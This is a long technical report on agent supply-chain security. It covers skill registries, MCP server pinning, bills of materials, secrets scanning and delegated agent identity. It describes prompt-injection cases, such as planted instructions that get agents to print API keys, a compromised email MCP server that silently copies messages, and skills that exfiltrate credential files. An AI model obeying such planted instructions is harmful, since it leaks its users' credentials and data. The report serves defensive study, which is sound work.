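These rates may not hold for current agents, because the test used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a pilot, the larger GPT-4o rejected values that were recognisably code, but values resembling ordinary arguments could still get through. The danger of passing untrusted text through a shell depends less on the model, since it exists wherever an agent has an unrestricted shell tool.

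### Instructions and printed credentials

A dependency scanner does not read the prose in SKILL.md, which can include instructions for the agent to install more software. The model reads this file whenever it uses the skill, but the agent's host program does not run the skill's setup script automatically.

Li and colleagues searched for twelve risky patterns, such as downloading a script and immediately running it. After correcting for false matches, they estimated that about 40 skills had a risky instruction in the setup script, 266 had one in the installation section of SKILL.md, and 910 had one somewhere in that file. Checking only setup scripts would miss nearly all of these skills. The study did not measure how often models follow the risky instructions.

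The accuracy of simple text searches depends on the pattern and where in the file it appears. For commands that download a script and immediately run it, 95% of matches under an installation heading were genuine, compared with 48% elsewhere in the file. Another pattern, for commands that place a secret in the program's environment, produced 2,232 of the 3,440 raw matches, mostly from security warnings and placeholders. A registry could automatically block download-and-run commands under installation headings, but blocking every match for the secrets pattern would annoy many authors.

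Printed credentials, which a later prompt injection could extract from the model's context, were rare. The static query flagged 2,511 skills, but many printed harmless information, such as a key's name or a server's address. Li and colleagues reviewed the 433 with evidence of a credential near the print command and confirmed 22 leaks. From a random sample of the rest, they estimated about 125 more, mostly in skills that read the secret in one function or file and print it in another.

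### Ranking the alerts

A team with limited time has a reason to start with alerts about a skill's own code, because roughly one in three of them was a confirmed flaw in the review, compared with one in 33 for dependencies. Li and colleagues recommend that registries follow this order and discard alerts for libraries that a skill uses only in development or never imports. Such libraries, together with those in test files, accounted for three quarters of the 21,012 skill-vulnerability pairs. In the example of 1,000 skills, limiting the queue to libraries that a skill imports at run time would shorten it from about 496 skills to 200.

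Severity ratings are a poor substitute for checking reachability. Of the advisories affecting ClawHub skills, 31% were rated high or critical, but only about 3% of the affected skills had any reachable flaw. A rating describes how much damage a flaw can do in general, not whether a particular skill's code can reach it.

Leaving the unreachable flaws in place indefinitely would be a mistake, because upgrading is often easier than proving that a flaw doesn't matter. A fixed release already existed for 98.6% of the dependency entries whose vulnerability was public at publication. Reachability is most useful for deciding what a person should investigate first, or whether a fix can wait when the upgrade would break something.

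A reachability test can also give a false sense of safety. Automated tools can trace calls from the program to the vulnerable function, but Google's *Project Source Scanning* documentation lists support for only some languages. Li and colleagues traced the calls by hand, assuming an attacker who controls only the content that the agent reads. An attacker who controls a web service that the skill contacts might reach other functions.

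The test also assumes that the agent uses the library only through the skill. An agent with a shell can write a short program that imports any library installed on the machine, so it could call a function that the delivery script never calls. The study's live test did not cover this possibility.

Malicious packages need separate treatment because some run their code during installation, so they can do harm even if the skill never imports them. Li and colleagues excluded three advisories about malicious releases from their reachability review, and a team that filters out unused packages should make the same exception. The OSV format helps because its sources include a database of malicious packages.

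### Unpinned servers and broad permissions

ClawHub contains skills before anyone has installed them. Kapner and colleagues studied the other end of the supply chain, using 3,171 public GitHub repositories, of which 2,660 were assembled agent setups and 511 were collections of skills. Their scanner, harness-eval, checked the configuration files, and a separate script repeated the checks. A language model judged unclear cases, such as templates and test files, and one of the researchers then reviewed the classifications.

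The most common security problem was an MCP server package without a fixed version, typically in an `npx` command like the shop's. It occurred in 260 setups, which is 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of those with MCP configuration. The second figure is more useful for someone who runs MCP servers.

The study also found that 67 setups (2.5%) had settings that let an agent run almost anything without asking. One such setting, `Bash(python:*)`, approves any Python program in advance. Another 101 setups (3.8%) and 19 skill collections (3.7%) had skills that requested similarly broad approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this approval lasts until the user's next message, and other rules can still block the action. Altogether, 409 setups (15.4%) had an unpinned server or a broad permission of either kind.

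Some of the original findings were wrong because the scanner misinterpreted one permission. The Unix program `find` searches for files but can also run other commands, so harness-eval treated blanket approval of `find` as approval to run anything. According to Claude Code's documentation, such approval does not cover the options that run commands or delete files. The script meant to verify the scanner contained the same mistake, so it did not catch the error. Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings after discovering it. The correction changed the totals only slightly, but the error is a good reason to test a scanner against the agent's real behaviour as well as against a second scanner.

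The study measures only declarations. It can show that an unpinned entry's version could change or that someone wrote down a broad permission, but not that the agent loaded the file, that an attacker could exploit it, or that a sandbox would have failed to contain the damage. The study also did not measure how many problems the scanner missed.

### Why pinning is not enough

Pinning protects against a bad new release by keeping an old one, which may have its own flaws. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) calls a dependency a "stale pin" if it was fixed at one version when a newer one was available. The copied `pip freeze` lists on ClawHub contain many stale pins. The people who made these lists followed the advice to name exact versions, and so preserved old vulnerabilities.

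He et al. simulated the trade-off by pinning all direct dependencies of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects, then reconstructing their dependency trees at five dates over a year. The average number of vulnerable dependencies rose from 2.13 to 2.70. The average number of links through which a malicious update could arrive automatically fell only from 432 to 428, because most dependencies are indirect and a project's own pins do not control them.

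In dependency trees of 498 or more packages, pinning increased exposure to malicious updates. When two parts of a program require incompatible versions of a library, npm installs both. Pinning makes such conflicts more likely, and each extra copy can bring in more unpinned libraries. This reversal is specific to npm. The simulation also assumed that nobody updated the pins during the year, so a team that updates them would have fewer vulnerable dependencies than the averages suggest. He et al. advise application developers to commit a lock file instead, which 44% of the projects outside the npm registry did.

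The case for pinning an MCP server is somewhat stronger than these averages imply. The agent connects directly to the server, so a malicious release of the server itself can do immediate harm. A pin blocks such a release even if the libraries the server depends on can still change.

But a server's behaviour can change even when its package version is pinned. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that load part of their code from elsewhere while running. It recommends that operators sign their lists of tools and that clients ask for approval again when a version changes.

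Users of a remote server have no package to pin. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. In 370 of these (4.2%), the network address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

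Kraishan also found that 40.6% of the servers with several versions had changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. This figure overstates the risk because it counts any rewritten description, including a corrected typing error. A larger gap is that the registry doesn't record tool definitions. If the operator of the shop's email server changed what `send_email` does, the registry entry could remain identical. Kraishan suggests that clients store a server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package, and alert the user when either changes.

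### Checking versions as the agent writes them

Coding agents add to the problem by choosing dependencies themselves, often from memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks and ran each three times. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected dependency, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Both agents did well when they used a package manager that looks up the latest release, but they failed every time with GitHub Actions, where they had no equivalent command and wrote the version from memory.

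YUL is a hook that checks each dependency against its registry before the agent can save the declaration. If the version is outdated or the package does not exist, YUL blocks the change and returns a correction. When the model first wrote an outdated version in runs with YUL, 93% of Opus runs and 96% of DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

The model still has to act on YUL's correction, and DeepSeek sometimes mistook it for a prompt injection. YUL's message recommended versions newer than any in the model's training data, and OpenCode returned it as an ordinary tool error without indicating that it came from a trusted hook. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and Opus followed them without flagging them as suspicious.

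YUL checks whether a release is the newest, but not whether it is safe. If an attacker publishes a malicious update, the hook could direct an agent to it within minutes. Some projects make their update tools wait several days before adopting a new release, so that others have time to discover an attack. Sharma and colleagues object that the delay also leaves known vulnerabilities in place longer.

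## Software bills of materials for agents

A dependency scan starts by identifying the packages a program contains. An SBOM records them in a file, so that an organization can check whether a newly reported vulnerability affects its software without examining the software again. The list must be complete, because if a library is missing, the organization may wrongly conclude that a flaw in that library does not affect its software.

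### What an SBOM records

An SBOM typically names the standard it follows, gives metadata about the document, and lists the components, according to *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026). Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project, as covering origin, licensing and security information. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7, which can describe software, hardware, outside services and machine learning models.

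The US government published its first list of minimum elements for an SBOM in 2021. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced it on 29 July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), co-authored with agencies from 13 other countries. The new document has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM, including its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does) and hash algorithm.

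The 2021 list called only for top-level dependencies, the packages a program uses directly. The new one calls for every component, including indirect dependencies. An SBOM may still leave out files that are not code, including security-relevant configuration files. This exception is small for ordinary software, but for an agent it covers the system prompt, the permission settings and the text of every SKILL.md. More than half of the skills on ClawHub were pure prose, so an SBOM could omit their entire contents and still be complete by this standard.

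Another, more helpful rule is that an author who can't fill in a field should mark the information as either unknown or deliberately withheld. The shop can't inspect the software on its remote email server, but it can list the server and mark the hash as unknown. Readers of the SBOM then know that the server exists and that the shop hasn't checked its code.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs a legal duty, unlike CISA's minimum elements. According to *zkSBOM* (2026), manufacturers of products with digital elements must create a machine-readable SBOM and keep it up to date. It must list at least the top-level dependencies. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM. In slides that predate the act's adoption, BSI (2024), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, explained that they must use it internally to manage vulnerabilities and give it to the market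 surveillance authority on request. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, the SBOM obligation applies from 11 December 2027.

The legal minimum is therefore lower than CISA's. A manufacturer could list an agent framework and omit all the libraries it brings in. The duty falls on those who sell products, whereas the shop only uses its agent. To see the SBOM of an agent product it buys, the shop will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

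### AI BOMs: models and datasets

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes the SBOM as a common core to which other inventories add their own fields. An AI BOM adds models and datasets. A version number is less informative for a model than for a library, because the model's behaviour depends on its training. If a widely used model turns out to have a backdoor, its users need to know which other models derive from it.

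The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for software bills of materials for AI systems in May 2026. The elements fall into seven clusters: metadata, system-level properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A model's entry includes its producer, its training methods, the model it was derived from and a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produces). A dataset's entry includes its origin and whether it contains sensitive data.

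Parts of an agent fit into this scheme. Producers can list external services and the protocols agents use to communicate under data flow, and tools under infrastructure software. They can also describe access controls and defences against prompt injection. But these entries describe the whole system, and there is no specific field for which agent may use which tool. The working group considered adding a separate element for a system's autonomy, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise. It decided against this and noted that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently.

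Working tools already exist for the model part of the inventory. The OWASP AIBOM Generator takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, collects the available metadata and produces a CycloneDX file with a completeness score. Its developers introduced it at a security conference in 2025 and had moved it to OWASP by December, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). The score measures how complete a model's documentation is, so a malicious model can still score highly. The tool also relies on metadata from publishers, which OWASP warns varies in quality.

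ALOHA, a research tool from D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), covers software projects that depend on Hugging Face models. Pitloom, presented on SPDX's *News & Announcements* page in October 2026, generates SPDX files for Python applications and AI models.

These tools would help the shop if it ran an open model on its own computers. If it rents a proprietary model, it has no access to the weights, so it can record only the name and version the provider gives. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests that providers issue a certificate linking a model's name to one specific version. The shop would still have to trust the provider, but it would have a signed statement to compare with later ones.

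### A bill of materials for the support agent

An agent BOM also records prompts, tools, MCP servers, skills, memory, permissions and the links between them. The table shows a short example for the shop, with invented details. The last column compares each entry with CISA's minimum elements, the G7 list and CycloneDX 1.7.

| Part | What the shop records | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Name, version, licence, hash | Standard SBOM |
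| Parcel-tracking library | Version 2.4.1, required by the delivery script | Standard SBOM |
| Delivery script | Name, version, hash | Standard SBOM |
| Email MCP server | Operator and network address; hash unknown | Standard SBOM, as a service |
| Language model | Name, version, producer; weight hash unknown | AI extension |
| Training data | Unknown | AI extension |
| System prompt | Hash, author, date of last change | No agreed field |
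| SKILL.md | Hash, marketplace, date of download | File entry optional; no agreed field for a skill |
| `send_email` | Description and parameters | No agreed field |
| Memory | Who can write to it, how long it keeps text | No agreed field |
| Permissions | Email to customers only, after staff approval | No agreed field |
| Links | Support agent may call `send_email` and the delivery skill | No agreed field |

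The link in the final row, between the support agent and `send_email`, does not belong in a standard SBOM's list of dependencies. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate, and the support agent would run without `send_email`.

The shop can still write all of this down. CycloneDX allows an author to attach extra names and values, called properties, to a component:

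```json
{
  "type": "application",
  "name": "support-agent",
  "version": "3.1.0",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "shop:prompt-sha256", "value": "9c1f..." },
    { "name": "shop:may-call", "value": "send_email" }
  ]
}
```

Another company's scanner could read this file but could not interpret `shop:may-call`. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, recommends registering a prefix such as `shop` as an official namespace. This prevents two organisations from using the same name for different things, but they may still use different names for the same thing. The guide also covers the prompt templates that accompany a model, but the shop's system prompt is a separate text that the shop wrote itself.

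Several groups have proposed common fields for agent bills of materials. The survey of threats and defences would require a hash of the system prompt and a record of the prompt's source. A hash is a sensible choice because a company can show which version of the prompt it used without revealing the text. The specification also includes each tool's permissions and, optionally, a hash of the agent's initial memory. The survey finds no equivalent for the prompt or permission fields in CycloneDX, a standard format for software bills of materials, and it provides no tool to fill in the fields it proposes.

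*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) goes into more detail on tools. Its "Semantic MCP-BOM" records each tool's description and parameters, which parameters are risky, and where the server requests validation or approval. A list of package versions would not reveal a change in any of these.

OWASP is working on a shared format called AgBOM, but it is not ready for use. *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is a work in progress whose example lists a finance agent as a service with properties attached. *AgBOM with SPDX* is still a request for contributors. Both underlying standards are also changing. In January 2026, the SPDX project released a first candidate for version 3.1, which extends its model to services and operations. CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 with features for coding agents.

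All of this work concerns what an agent's inventory should contain. It does not show how many agent frameworks or MCP servers publish any SBOM, or whether anyone fills in the fields that the standards define.

### How SkillFortify builds a lockfile

SkillFortify, a research tool presented in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), produces a BOM and a lockfile for skills. It first uses static analysis to estimate which resources each version of a skill can access, and whether it can read, write or administer them. The user then specifies the skills they want and the capabilities they are willing to allow.

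Next, SkillFortify turns the choice of versions into a logic problem. For every version v of every skill s, a variable x(s,v) is true if the installation includes that version. A solver looks for values that satisfy these rules:

- The installation contains at most one version of each skill.
- It contains every skill the user requested, in an acceptable version.
- If it contains a skill, it also contains everything that skill depends on.
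- It contains no two skills that conflict.
- If Cap(s,v), the set of capabilities a version needs, is not contained in A, then x(s,v) is false.

Ordinary package managers also handle versions, dependencies and conflicts, but have no equivalent of the last rule. Suppose version 1.4 of the delivery skill only needs to read from the network, while version 1.5 also writes files. A package manager would normally install 1.5 because it is newer. If the shop allows only network reads, SkillFortify must choose 1.4. If every version wrote files, the solver would find that no installation is acceptable and identify the rules responsible. The solver handled graphs of 1,000 nodes in a median of 27 milliseconds.

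SkillFortify writes the result to a file called `skill-lock.json`, which lists the chosen versions, the allowed capabilities and a SHA-256 hash of each skill's content. The installer recomputes each hash and compares it with the one in the file, so an edit to a skill's content would be detected even if the version number stayed the same. MCPShield, another tool that Bhardwaj discusses, similarly uses hashes to detect changes to MCP server configurations, but doesn't analyse what a server can do.

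The skill BOM uses CycloneDX 1.6. It lists each skill's identity, capabilities, dependencies and known vulnerabilities, along with a trust score that SkillFortify calculates. Existing vulnerability management software can import the file, though it may not be able to process the capabilities.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and its published F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 96.15% implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. But Bhardwaj also assembled the benchmark, and the tool's more elaborate analysis of information flow detected nothing that simple pattern matching missed. The result therefore supports the pattern matching but provides little evidence about the value of the formal methods.

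SkillFortify formally guarantees, within the limits of its mathematical model, that a skill it reports as safe cannot access resources beyond those it declares. The guarantee would not protect the shop from a skill that misuses its legitimate access. For example, a delivery skill with permission to use the network could send customers' tracking numbers to a stranger without exceeding its declared capabilities.

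### AgentHub and inventories in registries

A registry could require an inventory from everyone who publishes an agent. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, propose a registry for whole agents, modelled on npm and similar package registries. Each agent would have a signed manifest listing its capabilities, input and output types, protocols, permissions and SBOM-style dependencies. They compare the manifest with the permissions Android apps declare. Software could then read an agent's manifest and flag excessive permissions before anyone adopts the agent.

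AgentHub would keep the evidence for an agent's claimed abilities separate from the claims and tie each piece of evidence to a specific version, so a publisher couldn't advertise a new release with an older version's test results. It would also log changes to an agent's status (active, deprecated, retired or revoked) in a record that publishers could add to but not rewrite. Searches would take this status into account by default. On ClawHub, where most vulnerable skills stayed vulnerable for at least six months, a deprecated or revoked status could warn new users even if the author never released a fix.

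Pautsch and colleagues have built an open-source prototype that validates manifests at publication and stores the evidence and status logs. Their initial results cover how well people and programs can find suitable agents, but not whether the manifests are accurate. Much of the security design still needs research, including how to revoke an agent across several copies of the registry.

### Tools that arrive after the inventory

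All these inventories can go out of date even if the shop changes nothing. *MCPWorld* (2025) describes how an MCP client, on connecting to a server, requests a list of the tools the server offers. If the email server's operator adds a `delete_message` tool tonight, the support agent could have access to it by morning. Some developers want this flexibility. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), an agent system for scientific simulations, a new tool automatically becomes available to any agent whose system prompt grants permission to call it.

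CISA asks for a new SBOM with every new version of a program, but here the shop's program has no new version. Cloud software poses a similar problem. CISA acknowledges that such software may change so often that a constant supply of SBOMs would overwhelm both the producer and the operator, and suggests that they could capture snapshots automatically. CISA's "generation context" field would at least show whether an SBOM came from the source code or from a later stage.

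One response is to generate the inventory while the program runs. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) does this with three software modules. The first reconstructs the original environment, and the second monitors which dependencies the program loads and how they change. The third assesses whether a known vulnerability is exploitable under the actual conditions and records its assessment in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange).

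These assessments could save a lot of work. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in components listed in an SBOM are not exploitable in the product, and Li and colleagues found a similar result on ClawHub.

"Agentic" in the paper's title refers to the modules that maintain the inventory, which follow fixed policies and do not use a language model. In tests on data analysis workloads, the modules captured run-time dependencies better than established tools for recording how an analysis was run, and they added little computational overhead. Run-time inventories therefore look practical for ordinary libraries, but the tests did not involve agents that acquire new tools.

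A run-time inventory can also be incomplete because it lists only what the program has loaded so far, so `delete_message` might appear only after the agent has used it. AgentFlow's static BOMs, by contrast, include tools an agent may never call, but they miss some that it acquires later.

The shop could combine the two approaches by approving a list of tools before deployment and having the MCP client compare the server's current list with it at every connection. The client would block any new or altered tool until someone had reviewed it. Kraishan suggests storing a server's host and package fingerprint, and this approach would extend that to the definitions of its tools. The reviews would slow updates, and staff who see too many harmless changes may start approving them without reading them.

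Even this comparison would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. The survey of threats and defences describes how a compromised MCP server for Postmark, an email service, copied outgoing messages to an attacker by adding a hidden recipient. The survey argues that such attacks are "structurally undetectable" without an agent BOM, but this overstates what an inventory can do. If the server is a package on the shop's own machine, a hash would reveal that the package had changed, but the hash also changes with every legitimate update. If the server is remote, the shop has no file to hash and would be more likely to discover the attack by checking the recipients of sent emails.

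## Secrets scanning and agent identity

A shop might keep its email key in a configuration file. A dependency scan does not check for keys, and an SBOM may omit the file. Secrets scanning is meant to find such keys before an outsider does. A newer approach reduces the number of exposed keys by giving the agent its own identity and temporary permissions.

### How scanners recognise a secret

Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud access keys and `sk-` for OpenAI's keys. A scanner searches for the prefix followed by the right number of permitted characters, which rarely causes false alarms. Scanners also search for the first line of a private key file and for database addresses that contain a password. Prefix searches only work for providers that the scanner's developers know about, so keys for a new AI service can go undetected for a while.

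For keys without a known format, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. The word `password` scores 2.75 bits per character, while a string of 32 different characters scores 5. The scanner reports strings above a chosen threshold, often only if a name such as `token` appears nearby. This test misses passwords that people make up, such as `Summer2026` (2.9 bits). It can also mistake a file's hash for a key, so the hashes in a lockfile or an agent BOM may cause false alarms.

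In live validation, a scanner tests whether a suspected key still works by using it in a harmless request to the provider. If the provider accepts the key, the owner should revoke it immediately. A failed test is less informative. According to GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells secrets scanning and identity management, providers offer no means of validation for about 46% of critical secrets.

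### Where agents put secrets

The key in the shop's configuration file is in plain text, so an ordinary scanner can find it if it recognises the format. The scanner can find a key in SKILL.md or in a skill's code just as easily, so teams can adopt secrets scanning unchanged for these files.

Printed output is more difficult. Suppose the delivery script needs a key for the parcel carrier's service, and its author left in a line for debugging:

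```python
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["PARCEL_KEY"]}
print("request:", headers)
```

A secrets scanner finds nothing in a script that reads a key from an environment variable and prints it, because the code contains only the key's name. The operating system passes the value to the script when it runs. In a conventional program, the printed key might end up in a log that only staff can read, but an agent adds the script's output to its prompt. The key then goes to the model's provider and may remain in the saved conversation or the agent's memory. If the agent still has that text when it answers another support ticket, a customer could get the key by asking it to repeat the technical details of the last lookup.

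Taint analysis suits this problem better than a search for keys. The environment variable is the source, and `print` is the sink.

Skills can also reach secrets unrelated to their task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, with all the privileges of the program that started them. The delivery script could therefore read the email key as well as the carrier's key. Some skills also leave copies of secrets behind. For example, one that packages Mac applications wrote a private key to a temporary folder that other programs on the machine could read.

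GitGuardian analyzed data stolen in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. Each secret appeared in about nine places on average, for a total of 294,842. Most of the machines (59%) were build servers, so the figures do not describe a typical developer's laptop.

### GitGuardian's counts for public GitHub

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits and publishes the results each year in its *State of Secrets Sprawl* report. The 2026 edition covers commits made in 2025.

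| What GitGuardian counted | Number | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| New hardcoded secrets in public commits | 28.65 million | Up 34% from 2024 |
| Leaked credentials for AI services | 1,275,105 | Up 81% from 2024 |
| Unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files | 24,008 | 2,117 confirmed as valid |

Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, to about 1.94 billion, so the number of new secrets per 1,000 commits fell from roughly 15.8 to 14.8. GitGuardian's statement that leaked secrets are growing faster than the software ecosystem is therefore not true of 2025 if commits are the measure.

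AI-service credentials grew faster than commits but make up only about 4.5% of the total. They include 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. Such a key may belong to an agent, but it may equally belong to a chatbot or a student's experiment, so the number of keys measures the use of AI services more than the security of agents.

The MCP figure is the most relevant to the shop. The 2,117 valid secrets are 8.8% of those found, which is a minimum because many of the others could not be tested. GitGuardian attributes much of the problem to setup guides, which often tell users to put a key directly into a configuration file or a command. Developers who do this are following the server's documentation, so rewriting the guides might prevent more leaks than adding another scanner.

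GitGuardian does not state how many MCP configurations it examined, so a rate cannot be calculated from these counts. The counts also cannot show how many MCP servers rely on static keys and how many use OAuth, a standard for granting temporary access without putting such keys in the file. If a server uses OAuth properly, its configuration contains no secrets for a scanner to count. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in large numbers, and its totals depend on which kinds of secrets its software can detect.

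After a scanner finds a leaked key, the owner still has to revoke it at the provider. Deleting the key from the file is not enough, because Git keeps earlier versions. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Leaks in 520 skills

GitGuardian's data covers what developers commit, but not what an agent exposes while it runs. Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of exposure in skills. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace. They defined a leak as exposing a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill's stated purpose neither declares nor requires.

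The researchers narrowed the sample in stages. A keyword search removed 8,343 skills that never mentioned credentials. They then analyzed the text and code of the remaining skills and kept 3,156 in which a credential appeared to reach a network request, a log or a file, or the text contained suspicious instructions. They ran each of these in Claude Code inside a sandbox with traceable fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the content it read. This left 1,427 suspicious skills, which three of the researchers reviewed by hand.

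In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed credential leaks. Of these, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. The other 907 suspicious skills were using credentials as their documentation described, such as sending a key to the service it belonged to, so almost two thirds of the alerts were false alarms even after a test that ran the skills.

Debug output was the most common mistake, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in careless skills (73.5%), or 59% of all 1,708 problems when those in malicious skills are included. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access token along with the refresh token used to obtain new ones. The researchers extracted both tokens in the sandbox with a planted instruction.

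Only 107 of the 437 careless skills contained a hardcoded credential, which is what conventional scanners look for. 352 exposed credentials through output, and some did both. Running a secrets scanner before publication is still worthwhile, but it would miss the leaks in most of the careless skills.

Chen and colleagues also report that 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) required reading the text and code together. For example, one malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credential file to a stranger. The description makes the leak obvious because a weather forecast does not require that file.

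Only 198 of the 3,156 candidates came from the text analysis alone, so the code analysis had already flagged at least 199 of the 397 cases and did not miss three quarters of leaks. It could detect that a credential was going somewhere, but the reviewers needed the description to decide whether it was supposed to go there.

The study's claims about exploitability need more caution. It reports that 466 of the affected skills (89.6%) leaked credentials during normal execution, but in its own tests only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and in at least one run where the content contained hostile instructions.

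Some of those 237 leaks may not have been caused by the skills. One of the planted instructions told the agent to output the API key, and the agent could read the fake keys itself. Running the same attack on an agent without the skill would have shown how often the skill made a difference, but Chen and colleagues describe no such test. The study also probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis did not follow a credential from one variable to another.

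After the researchers reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials. But some of the deleted credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of the original repositories. Those credentials still worked unless their owners had revoked them.

Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from a tool's output before it reaches the model. This would adapt secrets scanning to agents by moving it from the repository to the running program. It would still miss the kinds of secrets that repository scanning misses. One skill in the study stored its secret in Base64, a simple encoding that hides the prefix scanners usually look for.

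### Why the ClawHub study found 22

Li and colleagues examined almost three times as many skills on ClawHub but confirmed only 22 that printed a credential, though the two studies counted different things.

| | SkillsMP | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 17,022 (sample) | 48,682 (entire registry) |
| What counts | Undeclared or unnecessary exposure in logs, debug output or API responses | Code that prints a real credential |
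| How researchers confirmed it | Running the skill, with and without an attack, then manual review | Manual review of 433 skills flagged by a static query |
| Skills confirmed | 352 (2.1%) | 22 (0.05%) |
| Estimated further cases | None given | About 125 |

Adding the estimated further cases raises the ClawHub rate to 0.3% and narrows the gap between the studies from about 46-fold to about sevenfold.

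Different definitions of a leak probably explain part of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues did not count server addresses as leaks, whereas Chen and colleagues' examples include service addresses and user IDs. Chen and colleagues also counted skills that leaked only under attack, which a code review might miss.

The mix of skills also affects the rate. Among ClawHub skills that contain code, the estimated rate is about 0.7%. Nobody has applied both methods to the same skills, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the skills and how much from the method. The ClawHub figure is more useful for estimating how often published code prints a key, and the SkillsMP figure for estimating what an attacker might get out of an agent that has the skill installed.

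### An identity instead of a stored key

Scanners can only react to keys that someone has already written down. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes a more basic weakness of API keys, which do not prove who is using them. If the shop's agent, its owner and a thief all use the same key, the email provider cannot tell them apart. The post also describes API keys as giving broad access to a service, although some providers let customers restrict them.

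The alternative is to treat the agent as a separate user. It has its own identifier, so its log entries are distinguishable from those of staff and other agents. When it needs access, it receives a token that covers a single task and expires within minutes. The token also records whose authority the agent is using.

The agent's program must first prove its identity to get a token, and storing a password for that purpose would bring back the original weakness. SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, lets the shop avoid storing a password in a file. A service on the same machine inspects the program, for instance by checking which system account started it, and then issues a short-lived credential.

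An agent's behaviour depends on more than its program, so some proposals tie its identity to other components. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes linking each identity to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking that evidence at every critical operation. This could detect a modified script or a substituted model, but not a malicious ticket, which changes neither. A company that uses a provider's hosted model would need the provider to supply the model's signature.

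Some large companies have built such systems. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, Uber gives its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at each step, so the final tool receives a record of the whole chain back to a person. Okta adds that most companies lack the engineers to do this themselves. Okta has an interest in saying so, since it sells a product for those companies, but the claim is plausible because the alternative, pasting a key into a file, takes a few seconds.

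### One delegated request

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to a service without revealing a password. Suppose Maria, who runs the shop's support desk, wants the agent to send email from the support account. The email provider has replaced its static key with OAuth.

1. The agent's program contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
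2. The program opens the authorization server's login page in Maria's browser. The request identifies the program, the MCP server and the permission it wants, `mail.send`. It also contains the hash of a random string that the program has just generated.
3. Maria logs in and approves the request. The program never sees her password.
4. The authorization server sends a one-time code to the program through the browser. The program returns the code with the original random string and receives an access token. A thief who intercepted the code could not use it without the string.
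5. A ticket arrives, and the model requests a call to `send_email`. The program exchanges its token for a narrower one that is valid for five minutes.
6. The program attaches the new token to the call. The MCP server checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and permissions, then sends the message and logs who authorized it.

The token in step 5 might contain these fields:

```json
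{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

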